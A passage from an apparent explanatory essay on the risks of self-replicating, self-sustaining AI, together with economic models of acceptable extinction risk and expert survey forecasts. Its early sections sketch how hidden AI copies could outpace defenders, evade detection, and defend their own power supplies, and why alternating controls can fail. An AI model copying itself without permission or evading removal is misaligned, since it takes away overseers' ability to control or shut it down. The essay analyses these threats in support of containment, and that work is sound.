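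Defenders would also struggle to keep removing copies at a fixed rate, because they would find the easy ones first. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 copies run on machines that nobody checks, and any copies they make are equally well hidden. Defenders remove 20% of the others each day. The total falls by two-thirds in about 18 days, so the defenders seem to be winning. But the hidden copies keep doubling, and after about 33 days the total is above 100,000 again.

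### Worms and toads

People can contain a spreading program without getting rid of it, as happened with the Conficker worm. It appeared in late 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. It infected millions of computers, and hundreds of thousands still carried it years later, mostly because nobody had updated them. By then it did little harm, since an industry group had taken over the internet addresses from which it received instructions.

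An AI that carried its own model would not need instructions from outside. Anthropic warned in October that there would be no central way to switch off replicating models, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic also expected them to spread slowly, which would give defenders more time.

Some invasive species have been removed after they spread, and others have not. In 1935 scientists released about 100 cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles, and Australia now has more than 200 million. In Britain, coypu, which are large South American rodents, escaped from fur farms. Trappers spent most of the 1980s catching them and had removed the last by 1989. It helped that the coypu lived mainly in one part of an island and that the government kept paying the trappers when hardly any animals were left.

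Self-sustaining AI could be harder to remove than invasive toads because its copies can cross an ocean in seconds, and some might plan ways to avoid being found. Software updates could make removal easier, since a manufacturer can update a million devices overnight. But they would help least on the devices that most need them, such as off-brand television boxes, which often get no updates at all.

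Even removing every running copy of the AI might not get rid of it permanently. Anyone who had kept the weights on a disk could start it again, much as a laboratory that keeps samples of an eradicated virus could release it. People would have to keep watching for new copies indefinitely, although after removing it once they would know what to look for.

### Big models and small ones

The most capable models are also the easiest to find, because they need scarce, expensive chips. A hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would take up 5 terabytes. One copy would need 63 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting them would cost roughly $110,000 to $180,000 a month at the prices Air and colleagues give. Cloud companies could ask who was paying and investigate suspicious customers. An AI might hide behind a front company or a human partner,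 but it would have to do so again for each new copy or small group of copies.

METR found that, in early 2026, a rogue group of agents inside a leading company would not have been very hard to stop. A small model spread across household devices would be much harder to remove, but it would be less capable and have far less computing power.

The danger is that the two kinds could converge. If models keep needing less hardware for the same ability, a future household device might run something as capable as today's best models. Defenders would have better AI too, but they would lose the protection that comes from big models needing rare chips.

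People could not stop a self-sufficient AI population by cutting off its electricity or refusing to sell it parts, because it would make both for itself. They would have to destroy or seize its power stations, which the machines might defend.

### Limiting copying in advance

Preventing uncontrolled copying would be easier than reversing it. Müller and colleagues warn about AI that controls its own reproduction, so an obvious precaution is to let AI systems copy themselves only with human permission.

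In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) works out what such a rule would have to cover. Before releasing a system, developers would specify who may copy it, what the copies inherit, and what resources they can obtain. Cadotte models this on how the body controls which of its cells may divide.

Checking one agent at a time would not be enough. Suppose a company allows its coding agents to copy themselves, and 100 copies escape in each generation. Monitors remove them fast enough that each escaped copy leaves only 0.8 successors on average, so every escaped lineage eventually dies out. But new ones keep arriving, and the number at large settles at

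100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500.

If the number of legitimate agents at the company keeps growing, the number that escape will grow too, and the escaped population can grow without limit even though each lineage in it eventually dies out.

Cadotte also shows that either of two rules can eliminate a population if people always apply it, but that alternating between the two can fail. Suppose agents on servers can copy themselves only to phones, and agents on phones can copy themselves only to servers. Each makes two copies and then stops. If defenders always block copying from phones, the server agents make phone agents, which leave no copies. Always blocking copying from servers works too. But if defenders block copying from phones in one generation and from servers in the next, the agents can always get through, and their number doubles every generation. So governments that each have a sound policy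 might still fail together if they don't coordinate.

Cadotte proves that, under certain conditions, the expected harm from unauthorised copies stays below a limit, but those conditions depend on someone enforcing the rules. A person who deliberately released an agent outside the authorised system would not be following those rules. Agents that copied themselves only when allowed could still harm people in other ways.

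For physical machines, the best safeguard may be to withhold something they need. Alex Ellery is designing machines that would build copies of themselves on the Moon. If each made two more, 13 generations would produce about two million. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, propose several layers of protection, including fixed neural networks that can't learn and codes that correct copying errors. The machines would also depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth and on metals from a central store at the lunar south pole, so people could cut off either supply to stop them from multiplying.

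The salt supply works as a switch because salt is scarce on the Moon. Ellery and Eiben point out that it wouldn't work on Mars, and on Earth machines could get salt from the sea. Advanced chips might serve the same purpose here as long as people control the factories that make them. But Ellery and Eiben note that central supplies become bottlenecks as the number of machines grows. Owners would then have a commercial reason to set up local supplies, which would remove the switch.

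### A break-even rule

No safeguard is certain to work, so people would have to decide how much risk to accept. In the simplest version, extinction has a value of zero, the present path has a value of P, and a good outcome from self-sustaining AI has a value of G. If the chance of extinction is x, the gamble is better on average than the present path when

(1 − x) G > P, or x < 1 − P/G.

If the good outcome is worth 1.5 times the present path, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. This seems alarmingly high, but it follows from valuing the good outcome at 50% more than everything people would otherwise have.

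The limit depends heavily on how bad the bad outcome would be. Takeover might leave people alive but powerless. If that were the only thing that could go wrong, and it were worth half as much as the present path, the limit would rise to 50%. If people or AIs instead suffered so badly that the outcome was much worse than extinction, with a value of −1, the limit would fall to 20%. In general, the limit is (G − P)/(G − B), where G, P and B are the values of the good outcome, the present path and the bad outcome.

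The present path could also include advanced AI that still needs people. If such AI were worth 1.4 and self-sustaining AI were worth 1.5, taking the extra risk would gain only 0.1. People should then accept an additional extinction risk of at most 1 − 1.4/1.5, or about 7%.

### The value of waiting

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but people can also wait. If they decide not to build self-sustaining AI this year, they can still build it next year, but if they build it and it causes human extinction, they can't undo that. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying a technology with large benefits can be best if its harms are partly irreversible.

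Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe and would cause extinction. If a good outcome is worth 1.5 and the present path is worth 1, launching now is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 on average. But suppose ten years of research would reveal whether the system was safe, and the delay would reduce the value of a good outcome by 5%. People would launch the system if it was safe and keep the present path otherwise, so waiting would be worth about 1.34. Waiting would still be better than launching now if the research caught only some unsafe systems, as long as it caught more than 30% of them.

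However, delay also does harm. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. AI would not have saved all of them, and certainly not immediately, but a delay would mean that some people die who could have lived. Everyone would also stay poorer for longer. The research done during a delay has to reduce the risk enough to justify these harms, and a delay without that research may achieve nothing. If one country waits while a less careful one goes ahead, the risk could even rise.

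### Wealth and longer lives

The benefit of the good outcome depends partly on how quickly extra wealth adds less to well-being as people get richer. Jones, an economist at Stanford, represents this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so going from $80,000 to $160,000 a year helps as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. If γ is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a certain level, however much money a person has.

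Jones estimates how close Americans are to the ceiling from how much they are willing to pay to avoid a risk of death. They value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American's life today is 6, the ceiling is 7 if γ is 2. Even infinite wealth would then make life only one-sixth better, so the break-even rule would allow a risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or 14%. If γ is 1, a person who became 55 times richer would reach 10 on the same scale, and the rule would allow a risk of up to 40%.

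In Jones's first model, people can run a powerful AI for as long as they like. Each year it raises their consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of causing extinction, a figure that Jones made up. As people get richer, they value a year of life more compared with further growth, so at some point they should stop. If γ is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and taking a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't run the AI at all for either value of γ.

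Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they should be willing to take more risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, and would still want to run the AI at a 2% yearly risk of extinction. But everyone faces the same risk, so any decision would be too risky for some people or too cautious for others.

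Jones's second model allows for AI to lengthen people's lives. People choose once whether to use AI, and the risk comes all at once. Without AI, the economy grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10% a year or everyone immediately becomes infinitely rich. The table gives the largest extinction risk people should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and lives twice as long |
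|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, doubling the length of life matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra wealth improves each year of life by less and less, up to a limit, but a person who lives twice as long has twice as many years to enjoy. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine that lengthens life, unless people can keep benefiting from extra wealth almost without limit.

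These results assume that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that this could justify more caution. The model also leaves out safety spending and the option to delay. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* allows for a pause. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best for some of the values tested.

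### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom considers only people alive today and compares them to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but without one the disease eventually will. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for about another 1,400 years. By the break-even rule, launching it would raise their life expectancy if the chance of immediate extinction was below

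1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The 97% figure is the level of risk at which AI would stop raising life expectancy, which doesn't make it a risk anyone should accept. It also depends on a medical revolution. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be one third.

Most people also don't value a very long life in proportion to its length. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Some of his models therefore give less value to each additional year, using estimates from health economics. With the estimate he uses, the simple limit falls only from 97% to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

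Caution seems more sensible when people can wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting a little longer is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of a disaster by more than it increases people's chance of dying before the launch. The table applies this model to people who have 40 years left to live on average, but would live another 1,400 years after a successful launch.

| How fast the risk falls | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
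|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | None |
| 10% a year | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% a year | 2½ years | 4 years |

(A fall of 10% a year means from 50% to 45%, not to 40%.) A long wait makes most sense when the risk falls at a moderate rate, because many people would die waiting for a small improvement if it fell very slowly, and they wouldn't have to wait long if it fell quickly.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A longer pause would make sense if ordinary medicine first found a way to slow ageing. Tests could also help, since people could launch early if a system passed and wait if it kept failing.

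The best time also depends on who is choosing. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little to lose by going early, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom calls the argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65, so this is partly a disagreement about the risk to people now alive.

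The surgical comparison leaves out patients' concern for their children, who would also die in an extinction. Most patients would want their children to survive even if the operation failed, and many people would give up years of their own lives to make that more likely.

### Counting future generations

A long delay does much less harm, relative to what is at stake, if future generations count. Suppose humanity could otherwise last another million years. Delaying the benefits of AI by a century would then lose at most one ten-thousandth of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. People alive today would lose nearly everything AI could offer them, because almost all of them would be dead by the time the benefits arrived.

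Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper shows how even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

But caring about future generations doesn't always mean favouring delay. Other dangers, such as engineered diseases, could cause extinction in the meantime, and a well-aligned superintelligence might help to prevent it. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, a century's delay would add a risk of nearly 10%. The delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by at least about that much. Someone who expects a long and safe future without AI should therefore be far more willing to wait than someone who thinks humanity is unlikely to survive without it.

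In Jones's second model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether people live longer. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if they double. Jones explains the increase with a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born every year. If they live twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time, so someone who counts all their lives equally would accept a 50% chance of extinction to double lifespans.

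This result depends heavily on the choice being now or never. If people could wait a century and then get the same longer lives at a much lower risk, all later generations would still benefit. Someone who cares about the distant future would then have a strong reason to wait, unless other dangers made waiting too risky.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest relevant survey, which asked AI researchers about these risks in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, and were 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

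In response to one question, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some gave much higher numbers. The figure of roughly 19% that Salib and Goldstein cite comes from a related question about losing control of AI.

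In answer to another question, researchers divided 100% among five possible outcomes of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome, and 59% of pessimists gave at least 5% to the extremely good one. The earlier survey used the same five outcomes in 2022, and AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives a median of 5% for the worst.

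The survey invitation didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts found the same 5% median among respondents who had given the subject little thought. This suggests that the median wasn't raised much by worried people being more likely to answer. Choosing people because they are interested makes a much bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% on a similar question, which the audience at a Harvard event answered before anyone had spoken.

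Knowing how AI works doesn't make researchers good at forecasting its effects. Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably has a lot to do with how the questions were worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the criticism that attention to speculative disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination. That is a fair concern about priorities, but it has no bearing on whether 5% is too high.

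More recent forecasts come from a monthly survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel includes 339 experts, among them AI specialists and economists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. In April and May 2026, panelists predicted how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive effect.

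In later rounds, the panel compared a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 with one in which it can match or surpass the best people at both intellectual and physical work. The risk figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), are for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The forecasts of benefits come from the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

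| Experts' median forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

Under rapid progress, the experts also expected rich economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently. These benefits are large, but far smaller than the ones Jones and Bostrom consider. If growth rises from 2% to 5%, lives lengthen in the same proportion as in the forecasts, and γ is 2, Jones's second model gives a limit of about 8%. Without the longer lives, the limit would be only 3%.

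The experts' estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 is, coincidentally, also 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress. If every such catastrophe meant extinction, the benefits and risks would roughly cancel out. But most disasters that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions alive, so the benefits look larger on these figures. The comparison is rough because it combines separate median forecasts, treats growth in one year as permanent, and leaves out the risk of a takeover in which few people die.

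The panel expected people's satisfaction with their lives to stay at around 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 however fast AI advanced. If they are right, extra wealth would do people less good than the growth figures suggest, which fits Jones's higher values of γ better than the lowest. But some panelists expected satisfaction to stay flat because most people wouldn't receive much of the wealth. If so, the problem would be how the wealth is distributed.

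Respondents to these surveys answered questions about advanced AI in general, not about whether self-sustaining AI would do more good than harm. A researcher could expect great benefits from machines that people still maintain, or fear extinction from a virus that someone designs with AI's help. A high chance of either outcome therefore doesn't show whether people should let AI run its own power stations, or whether keeping it dependent would prevent a disaster. It would be more useful to ask for the chances of very good and very bad outcomes in two worlds with equally capable AI, one where it still needed people to keep running and one where it didn't.
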